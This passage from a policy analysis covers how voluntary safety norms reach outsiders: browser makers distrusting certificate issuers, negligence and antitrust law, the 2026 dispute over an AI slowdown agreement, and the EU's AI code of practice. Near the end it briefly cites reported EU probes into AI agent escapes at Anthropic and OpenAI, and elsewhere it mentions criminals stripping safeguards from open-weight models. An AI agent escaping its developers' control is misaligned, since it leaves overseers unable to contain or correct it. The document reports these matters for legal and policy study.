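The two issuers in that headline were Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome stopped trusting certificates they issued after July 31, 2025, for much the same reasons as it did Entrust's. Bug.hr's *Google odbacuje traljave certifikatore* reports that, by Google's count, such removals happen about once every 15 months.

The case of eMudhra, an Indian issuer, was much more urgent. In April 2025 its staff created a set of intermediate keys and wrote a program to move them between two makes of secure hardware. A faulty line in the program reduced some of the keys to numbers below 256, one of them to 4, so an attacker could have found them by trying every possibility. On October 17, 2026 an independent researcher reported eight weak keys to the browser makers.

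Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys within hours, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Google then removed one of eMudhra's two roots from Chrome's list, but kept the other while it gave the company time to answer questions about how it had handled its keys. In November, Google explained in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that the answers had not ruled out further danger, and that Chrome would reject certificates issued after November 16. Google warned that it would act sooner if eMudhra broke the rules in the meantime.

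Browser makers chose different penalties. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Google and Mozilla let the older certificates run until they expired, but Microsoft planned to remove all ten of eMudhra's remaining roots from November 16, and Apple was to end trust in every certificate on November 30. Sada El-Balad's *أجهزة Apple قد توقف دعم مواقع تستخدم شهادات emSign اليوم الإثنين* (2026) describes how Cornell and Stanford had to warn their users before Apple's deadline. The universities had done nothing wrong, but even a staged removal puts part of the burden on an issuer's customers.

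There is no confirmed evidence that anyone used the weak keys in an attack, so this seems to have been a near miss. The audits also failed, because eMudhra passed two yearly audits during the roughly 18 months that the certificates were public. No rule required anyone to test the strength of a new key, so an auditor with a checklist could easily have missed the fault. eMudhra also held an Indian government licence to issue digital signatures, but this did not help it with the browser makers.

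### How the Forum cut certificates to 47 days

To change the Baseline Requirements, a member drafts a ballot, finds other members to endorse it and puts it to a vote. In April 2025 the Forum voted to shorten the maximum life of a website certificate. Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy, gives the new limits as 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

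A shorter life limits the damage from a stolen or faulty certificate, because the certificate soon expires even if nobody revokes it. It also makes removing an issuer quicker. After the cut-off for Entrust, its last certificates could have remained valid for 398 days. Under the 2029 limit, an issuer's last certificates would expire within seven weeks.

Website owners who replaced a certificate about once a year will need to do so roughly eight times a year, which is hardly practical by hand. Issuers therefore need to offer automatic renewal, and Google's policy requires them to do so from March 2027.

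Because browser makers require issuers to follow the latest version of the text, the new limits also apply to issuers that abstained or never joined. No issuer voted against the change, and some may have felt they had little to gain by opposing it. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says that the Chrome team may pursue a proposal through the Forum or put it only in Chrome's own policy. A Sectigo executive had already told The Register in June 2024 that a 90-day limit was "looming". The industry did make a real decision by voting, but the issuers knew that a browser maker might impose a limit anyway.

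### Who checks the browser makers?

A few companies have great power in this system, and they do not always wait for the Forum to act. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome would stop trusting issuers' keys of a common type, called P-256, from March 15, 2027. UA.News' *Chrome перестанет доверять части HTTPS-сертификатов 15 марта* reported Google's estimate that such keys had directly signed 27.5% of new certificates in November. Website owners had a little over three months to replace those certificates.

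Google may have good reasons to hurry. Help Net Security's *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) reports Google's concern that a powerful enough quantum computer could forge signatures. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, has written that a reliable source told him P-256 may already be breakable, though the details are unclear. If the danger is real, letting Google decide quickly could be better than waiting for dozens of organisations to vote. But issuers cannot overrule Google if it has misjudged the deadline.

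An issuer can refuse to comply if it is willing to lose Chrome users. In 2026 Firmaprofesional, an issuer whose keys broke a rule in Chrome's own policy, decided to let Chrome phase out its certificates rather than ask for an exemption or apply with a new root. Losing Chrome users would ruin an issuer that mostly serves public websites.

Google consults issuers about its policy. Google's *Chrome Root Program CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025) reports that 19 issuers sent 98 comments on the draft of the 2025 version. Google revised the draft, then revised it again after eight of those issuers sent 21 more comments. Consultation probably prevents some impractical rules, but Google decides which comments to accept.

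Browser makers can also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Google runs its own issuer, Google Trust Services, so it sets conditions for its competitors. Mint's *eMudhra appoints KPMG as independent external reviewer after security incident* (2026) reports that when eMudhra left the business, it complained of rising costs and of large organisations that issue certificates free. eMudhra had an obvious reason to emphasise causes other than its own mistake, and website certificates brought in only about 1% of its revenue. Still, an issuer that charges for certificates is in a weak position when one of the companies judging it is also a competitor.

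The Entrust case does not look like an attempt to remove a competitor. The evidence was public, much of it came from Entrust's own reports, and Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust. Google's issuer has to file public incident reports too. These facts make abuse harder to hide, but Google could still be a little more patient with its own issuer than with others.

The weakest part of the system is that issuers have no right of appeal. Google reserves the right to add or remove issuers "at its sole discretion" and says it does not have to justify its decisions on admission. A broker expelled by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, whereas Entrust could reply on a mailing list, reapply later or look for grounds to sue, perhaps under antitrust law. An independent panel to review removals afterwards would correct some of this imbalance without delaying an emergency block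 like the one on eMudhra's keys.

### Why the threat works

The browser makers' threat works mainly because an issuer cannot get around them. Website owners will not pay for a certificate that makes browsers show visitors a warning, so an issuer that the main browsers stop trusting loses nearly all its public business. In the hypothetical ten-firm industry, a gatekeeper had to control more than $6m of a firm's yearly profit to make the firm comply. Browser makers control almost all the profit of a company that only issues website certificates.

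They can also see many of the violations. Every certificate is public, and a volunteer with the right software can check thousands of them. Nobody had to visit Entrust's offices to find the missing links. INPO has to send a team into a nuclear plant to get comparable information, and the public never sees the grades it gives. Some failures still go unnoticed, as eMudhra's weak keys did for 18 months, and others happen inside the issuer and don't show up in its certificates.

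Finally, browser makers can choose how severely to punish an issuer. Rejecting all of a large issuer's certificates at once would break many innocent websites and annoy the browser makers' own users, so if that were the only option, the issuer could reasonably expect them to back down. Rejecting only certificates issued after a set date avoids most of that damage. This works because website owners can switch issuers fairly easily, so browser makers can drop even one as large as Entrust. Cloud hosts and model repositories might be able to put similar pressure on AI developers, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a developer had broken a safety norm.

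## Courts: negligence claims against outsiders and antitrust limits on members

Courts can help apply a voluntary safety norm to firms that never joined the body that wrote it, but they can also penalize the body's members for putting too much pressure on those firms. A person injured by a careless outsider can cite the norm in a negligence claim as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. If members jointly shut an outsider out of a market, it can sue them under antitrust law and, in the United States, recover three times its losses.

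### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Norfolk, Virginia, towing barges of coal to New York. Two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs took shelter after their masters heard the weather forecast by radio, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held a tug owner liable for not supplying radios, although he found that only one line supplied them and the others left it to their crews. He reasoned that a reliable set cost little and would have brought the storm warning. A whole industry, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Formally, he found the tugs unseaworthy, a concept from shipping law, but courts have applied his reasoning to negligence ever since.

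The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats an industry's custom as evidence of whether a firm was careful. Following the custom suggests that the firm was careful and departing from it suggests that the firm was not, but neither settles the case. An outsider therefore can't escape liability just by showing that most firms ignore a norm, nor can a member rely on having followed a norm that was too weak.

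### A written standard that the defendant never adopted

*Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* was a South Carolina case about a nine-year-old girl who fell from the monkey bars at her school. Her lawyers wanted the jury to see guidelines from a federal consumer-safety agency and a voluntary playground standard from ASTM, a private standards body. The trial judge excluded both, and the jury found for the school district.

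The district argued that the documents were irrelevant because it had never adopted them. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court disagreed and upheld an order for a new trial. It reasoned that such safety standards help to show what care a defendant should have taken, even though they don't have the force of law. Although the defendant was a school district, the reasoning also covers a manufacturer that has refused to join its trade association, because the duty to take reasonable care, unlike an association's rules, does not depend on consent.

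The outside firm can still contest the standard in court by calling experts to testify that the standard is excessive, that it was written for a different kind of product, or that the firm achieved the same safety in another way.

The injured person must prove more than a departure from the norm. She must show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

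Causation can depend on how much the norm reduces risk. In the hypothetical ten-firm industry, an outsider had a 3% yearly risk of a serious accident and a complying firm had a 1% risk. Compliance would have prevented about two in three of the outsider's accidents. That is enough for a court that asks whether the failure to comply more likely than not caused the harm. If complying had cut the risk only to 2%, two in three accidents would have happened anyway, and a claimant with no better evidence would lose.

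These hurdles weaken the incentive to comply. To make an outsider comply, damages must exceed $200m per accident if every claim succeeds, and $400m if half fail. A start-up worth less than $400m could not pay that. Courts also rarely compensate firms for purely financial losses caused by a competitor's accident, so damages would mostly exclude the $900m that the nine rivals lose when customers desert the whole industry.

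### Could one developer's safety policy be used against another?

Several leading AI developers publish safety policies that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to use. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a policy. If most of these policies describe the same precaution, a person harmed by an outsider's model could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does.

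In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn that developers who skip the industry's leading safety practices may face much greater liability. Their examples include rigorous red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also think it is quite uncertain how courts will apply existing negligence law to AI.

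The argument would work best for a specific precaution that several developers describe in similar terms and actually take, such as testing before release whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. It would be weaker for a general promise to manage risk responsibly. An outsider with a less capable model could also argue that it needed fewer precautions than frontier developers do.

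A published policy can also be used against the company that wrote it, so its lawyers have some reason to keep it vague. SB 53 stops large developers from avoiding this risk by publishing nothing, but a vague policy would be nearly useless as evidence against other companies.

Causation would be especially hard to prove with open-weight models. If a criminal downloaded a model, removed its safeguards and used it in a cyberattack, the developer could argue that the criminal caused the harm, that a better safeguard would also have been removed, or that another model would have worked just as well. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, but the victim would have to answer all three arguments.

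### When members shut an outsider out

Courts can apply a norm to outsiders through negligence law only after an accident, so members may want to act sooner by refusing to deal with firms that do not follow it. Antitrust law limits how far members can do this together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification.

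Courts usually judge the writing of a safety standard under the rule of reason. A good standard helps buyers compare products and gives a small firm a way to prove that its product is safe. Antitrust problems arise when members use the standard to take away an outsider's customers or supplies.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), a guild of dressmakers wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying its members' designs, which was then legal. Members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, heard appeals from retailers accused of selling copies and fined its own members. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order to end the scheme, finding that it deprived outsiders of customers through an organised boycott. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its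 own courts and punishments, and held that private firms could not join together to punish copying even if copying had been illegal.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned safety testing by the American Gas Association, which gave a seal to the gas appliances it approved. Radiant Burners claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved models and just as durable, but the association rejected it twice. The company alleged that the tests were not objective and that competitors helped decide the results. Gas utilities that belonged to the association then refused to supply gas for the burner, so customers could not use it.

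A lower court dismissed the claim because the failure of one small manufacturer did not hurt the public. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas, if proved, would be illegal even without harm to the public. The Court did not decide whether the tests were fair. The seal alone might have been lawful, but the utilities made it a condition of supplying gas.

Later the Court became more tolerant of joint refusals to deal by groups with little market power. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) involved a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. The cooperative expelled Pacific without a hearing. This cost Pacific about $10,000 in rebates, though it could still buy from the cooperative as a non-member. The Court held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something a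 firm needs in order to compete, and it sent the case back for a fuller inquiry.

In *Allied Tube* (1988) the Court considered how members write a standard. Steel producers kept plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code by recruiting 230 people to join the association that publishes it and vote at its annual meeting. Allied Tube's recruits included the wife of a sales director. The producers paid more than $100,000 in expenses and won by 394 votes to 390. They broke none of the association's rules, and argued that they had the same right to influence the Code as to lobby a legislature, because so many governments would adopt it.

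The Court rejected that defence. Antitrust law generally protects people who petition the government, but the association was a private body with no public authority, and its members had money at stake. The Court reasoned that its standards deserve more trust when experts judge products on their merits and the procedure stops interested members from biasing the result.

The European Union asks similar questions in a more orderly way. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a standardisation agreement normally does not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

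- Any competitor in the affected market can take part in writing the standard.
- The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with it.
- Outsiders can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agreement that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the companies have to look at its actual effects. If it restricts competition, they need to show that the restriction is necessary to produce benefits that consumers share, and that enough competition remains. Under the guidelines, an agreement is restrictive by its nature if a manufacturers' association sets a standard and presses third parties not to sell products that fall short of it. An AI association that told cloud companies to drop non-compliant developers would come close to this.

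### The waiver dispute of 2026

AI developers faced a related but different question under antitrust law, which was how far they could restrain themselves. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He expected some of this to be "legally challenging". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he thought the government could stay out of the companies' discussions but should grant a "narrow waiver" for some of their safety talks.

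OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption. Three days after the essay, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

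Both companies could be right, because it depends on what they want to agree. Sharing a newly discovered way to break a model's safeguards is unlikely to trouble a court. An agreement to delay new models is much more dangerous, because Felstead describes limits on output as the typical example of what antitrust law forbids. He compares three designs, based on a proposal in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

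1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
2. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and can trigger a pause. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one developer's failed test would still hold back its competitors.
3. The developers sign a formal pact to pause. A court might condemn this without considering its benefits.

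The features that would make a pact work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead points to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI developers could reply that their products threaten people who never bought them. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that argument, but few companies would want to spend years in court testing it.

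Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, was more worried about outsiders. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion. It also reports an objection from Cohere, a smaller AI company. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

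Other current and former officials were sceptical of an exemption but not of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once held that job, said the law does not prohibit real collaboration on safety. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, AI developers could probably share incident reports, defensive techniques and information about weaknesses in their models, but the statement offers little support for discussing release dates.

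The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers such arrangements only in part. For research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government, the Act guarantees review under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. But a standards body's protection does not extend to the companies that take part in it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about certain dangers, including loss of control over AI systems.

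### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first legal challenge came on September 18, 2026, when four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

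Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Both concessions follow the law, since a company acting alone has made no agreement and antitrust law generally protects lobbying.

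SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on November 16. The ruling did not decide whether the four companies broke the law.

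The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their claim. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Four executives supported the same plan on the same day, which is suggestive, but in doing so none of them promised to delay a particular model. The plaintiffs also sued six days after the essay, when a slowdown had hardly had time to make anyone's subscription worse.

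Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because it is expensive to defend and damages are tripled if the plaintiff wins. Official guidance would only partly help. Companies would know when the agencies will not take action against them, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and judges could find the guidance persuasive but would not have to follow it.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a U.S. Chamber of Commerce question that November nevertheless preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber had asked whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven answers anonymously, so they are a sample of expert opinion, not a survey. One expert suggested the Justice Department and the FTC could review specific proposals in advance, and warned that industries had often used safety to justify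 standards that hurt competition. Another thought a standards body could address safety concerns under existing law. A third objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because they have no expertise in doing so and other social goals might soon get the same treatment.

One expert opposed an exemption for the opposite reason, arguing that developers could not be trusted to protect the public and that the government should regulate them in advance. In an essay quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The magazine objects that heavy regulation would crush new companies. But Felstead points out that a legal duty to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because competitors who obey the same law are not conspiring.

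### Safer and riskier forms of pressure

An antitrust waiver allowing the leading developers to talk to each other would not by itself let them punish a firm that stayed outside. The stockbrokers could give outsiders worse prices because Congress had expressly allowed it, but AI developers have no such permission. The table gives a rough idea of the American antitrust risk of the main kinds of pressure developers could use.

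| What members or their partners do | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a standard that anyone may use or ignore | Low | It informs buyers and leaves them free to choose |
| Share technical reports of incidents and threats | Low | The reports need not reveal prices or product plans |
| Ask the government to make the standard compulsory | Low | The law generally protects lobbying |
| A customer, insurer or cloud company decides alone to require a test | Usually low | There is no agreement between competitors |
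| Award a seal to products that pass a shared test | Medium | Competitors could use unfair tests to exclude a rival |
| Agree not to supply, host or buy from outsiders | High | It is a boycott, especially dangerous if outsiders have no alternative |

Suppose three cloud companies rent out most of the computing power that AI developers use, and each requires its customers to pass the same safety test. If each chose the test for its own reasons, an outsider would have little basis for a claim under section 1, although a company with monopoly power can break a separate antitrust rule by acting alone. If the three companies met and agreed on the requirement, the outsider would face the same requirement but could sue all three. Browser makers also face less antitrust risk when they act separately. Google, Mozilla and Apple each announced their own decision on Entrust, with different dates.

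A seal of approval carries less antitrust risk if outsiders can get it on the same terms as members. IATA, for example, sells its airline audit to non-members. An AI association that did the same could also use independent testers, give developers written reasons for a failure and let them appeal to people who do not work for their competitors. These safeguards would not guarantee that the association won a lawsuit, but they would have made it much harder for Radiant Burners to argue that its rivals had rigged the test.

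## The EU's AI code of practice: signing, signing in part and refusing

A developer that refuses to sign the European Union's AI code of practice must still obey the EU's AI Act, which applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The code is one way to show compliance with the Act. Refusing to sign therefore frees a developer from far fewer obligations than staying out of a trade association usually does.

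General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that independent experts drafted the EU's code for these models in a process with nearly 1,000 participants. The code is not strictly an industry norm, since no industry body wrote it, but each company may sign or decline.

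### What the Act requires of everyone

Article 53 applies to all providers, the Act's word for companies that put models on the market. They must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

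Article 55 of the AI Act adds further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but can argue that its model is an exception. These provisions appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026.

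The Act also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there, unless the model is openly licensed and poses no systemic risk. The representative checks the provider's paperwork. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission therefore has a local contact, and possibly a source of information about violations, even for a developer that has not signed the code.

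### What a signature is worth

The code dates from July 10, 2025 and has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act, and the chapter on safety and security to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

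A signatory can point to the code instead of persuading the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. This saves work but does not prove compliance. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, rules out the "presumption of compliance" that a law firm's guide, UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, said signing should bring. Following a harmonised standard, which Europe's official standards bodies would write, does create such a presumption. Once they publish one, providers can no longer rely on the code for the duties that the standard covers.

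Signatories may also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a new signatory needs time to carry out every measure, the AI Office will not necessarily treat it as having broken the code. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, and signatories will then decide whether to sign the new text. Chrome's policy, by contrast, requires certificate issuers to follow the latest version of the Forum's rules.

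### Three responses to the code

The table shows how each group has to demonstrate compliance.

| | Full signatories, such as OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright (Article 53) | By following the code | By another adequate method | By another adequate method |
| Safety and security (Article 55), for models with systemic risk | By following the code | By following the code | By another adequate method |
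| What the Commission has to check | Whether the company follows the code | The code on safety, the company's own methods on the rest | The company's own methods |

The Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. About 26 companies had signed by August 1, 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, so the drop does not prove that companies withdrew. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of popular open-weight models, are not on the list. The AI Act still applies to any models they place on the EU market.

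xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the Commission still lists under that older name, signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach, in a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is partial participation, but it does not lighten xAI's legal duties. The company still needs a copyright policy, and has to satisfy the Commission about it without the code's help.

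Fortunately for safety, xAI objected to the copyright chapter and not the safety chapter. Under the Act, providers whose models pose no systemic risk need only meet the Article 53 duties, and most of the smaller signatories have little need for the safety chapter.

Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission expects a company that refuses to sign to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the law, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. If the code calls for one kind of test before release and the company uses another, it would have to explain why its own test meets the same legal duty. A company that rejected the code therefore still has to study it closely, because the code becomes the benchmark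 for the company's own measures.

Meta may find this fairly easy, because it had already published its own safety policy when it refused to sign. The public may find the result hard to judge, because the Commission has to keep trade secrets in such material confidential.

### How much harder is life for a refuser?

The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply. For signatories, the Commission will concentrate on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

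In the same article, Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That seems exaggerated. Extra scrutiny is a burden, but Meta accepted it and continued to operate in Europe.

Suppose following the code would cost a developer €10m a year, while its own methods would cost €7m. Refusing to sign saves money if the additional reports and evaluations cost less than €3m. But the cheaper methods must still satisfy the Act, so the saving is legitimate only if they achieve the same result more efficiently. If they achieve less, the developer is relying on the AI Office not to notice.

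Whether that bet is a good one depends on the AI Office's staff. Checking a company against a known text is easier than assessing a safety system that the company designed itself, so each refuser takes up more staff time than a signatory. The SEC had a similar problem with brokers outside the NASD, who tied up its examiners for years. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that supervising AI agents will take technical expertise that governments struggle to provide. They also find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. If they are right, misuse is the area where refusers have the most room to do less than signatories.

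However, they warn that the code could weaken the limits on AI agents by leaving so much to providers' discretion.

Meta did sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, in the summer of 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says that this code has separate sections for companies that provide AI systems and companies that use them, and that a company may sign either one. Companies that refuse this code, too, may face greater scrutiny. Meta had been labelling AI images since 2024, so the code probably required less change from it, and Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that Meta wanted the rules to stay practical. Companies seem to sign when a code is close to what they already do, much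 as Responsible Care got chemical makers to take steps that already saved them money.

### The power to give a code "general validity"

The Act originally appeared to let the Commission extend a code to firms that had not signed it. Under the old Article 56(6), reproduced in RGPD's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, the Commission could approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union". It does not seem to have used this power. Finding the code adequate was a separate and weaker step. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, abolished the power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and formal approval was not strictly necessary.

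General validity probably would not have bound Meta anyway. Article 53 lets a provider that does not adhere to "an approved code of practice" show compliance by other means, so the legislators evidently expected some companies to stay outside a code even after approval. The EU's data protection law also uses the phrase "general validity" for codes of conduct that remain voluntary. In both laws, the phrase most naturally means that companies can rely on the code in every member state.

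The 2026 amendment gives some support to the stronger reading, because it describes the abolished power as one of several for adopting "harmonised conditions", which sounds more like a rule for everyone. But the Act's original preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, presents general validity as an alternative to "common rules", which are the more obvious tool for binding a firm that refuses to sign.

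Under Article 56(9), the Commission can adopt common rules only if no code was ready by August 2, 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The code was ready in time and was judged adequate, so the Commission cannot use this power for now. The result is slightly perverse, because firms that have not signed could all face compulsory rules if the code is bad but remain free to use their own methods if it is good.

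Article 41 also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable standard. A provider that followed them would also be presumed to comply, but it could use a different solution if it justified that solution as at least as good. The EU has fairly consistently preferred to require a result and let firms choose how to achieve it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

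Providers have had duties under Articles 53 and 55 since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

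The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for refusing to sign the code. The maximum fine for Meta, which took in about $165bn in 2024, would be almost $5bn. That far exceeds the $60m needed to deter violations in the hypothetical ten-firm industry, where regulators caught an offender one year in ten. A developer with a turnover below €500m faces at most €15m. If it saved €6m a year by breaking the rules, the Commission would have to impose the maximum fine more than two years in five to make violations unprofitable. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw its model, which might deter such a developer more than the fine.

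By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any AI Act case against Meta or another company that had declined the code. The first companies to attract its attention were signatories. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had also mentioned incidents at Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It is too early to conclude that companies that refuse the code are treated leniently, but signing it clearly does not protect a company from investigation.

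Meta has also faced EU action under competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the competition case, MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes an order to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. The Digital Services Act investigation was close to a settlement in late November. At the same time, the Commission confirmed that Meta planned to launch its AI agent, Muse, in the EU, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. If the model behind Muse poses systemic risk, the launch could become an early test of how much the Commission demands from a company that has not signed the code.

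### How farmers' rules become compulsory

EU farm law goes further and can make outsiders follow a private body's own rules. Under Article 164 of Regulation 1308/2013, the main EU law on farm markets, a recognised organisation of producers can ask its government to extend some of its rules to everyone in the same area of production. An interbranch organisation, which brings together farmers and the companies that process or sell their products, can do the same.

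Several conditions protect the outsiders:

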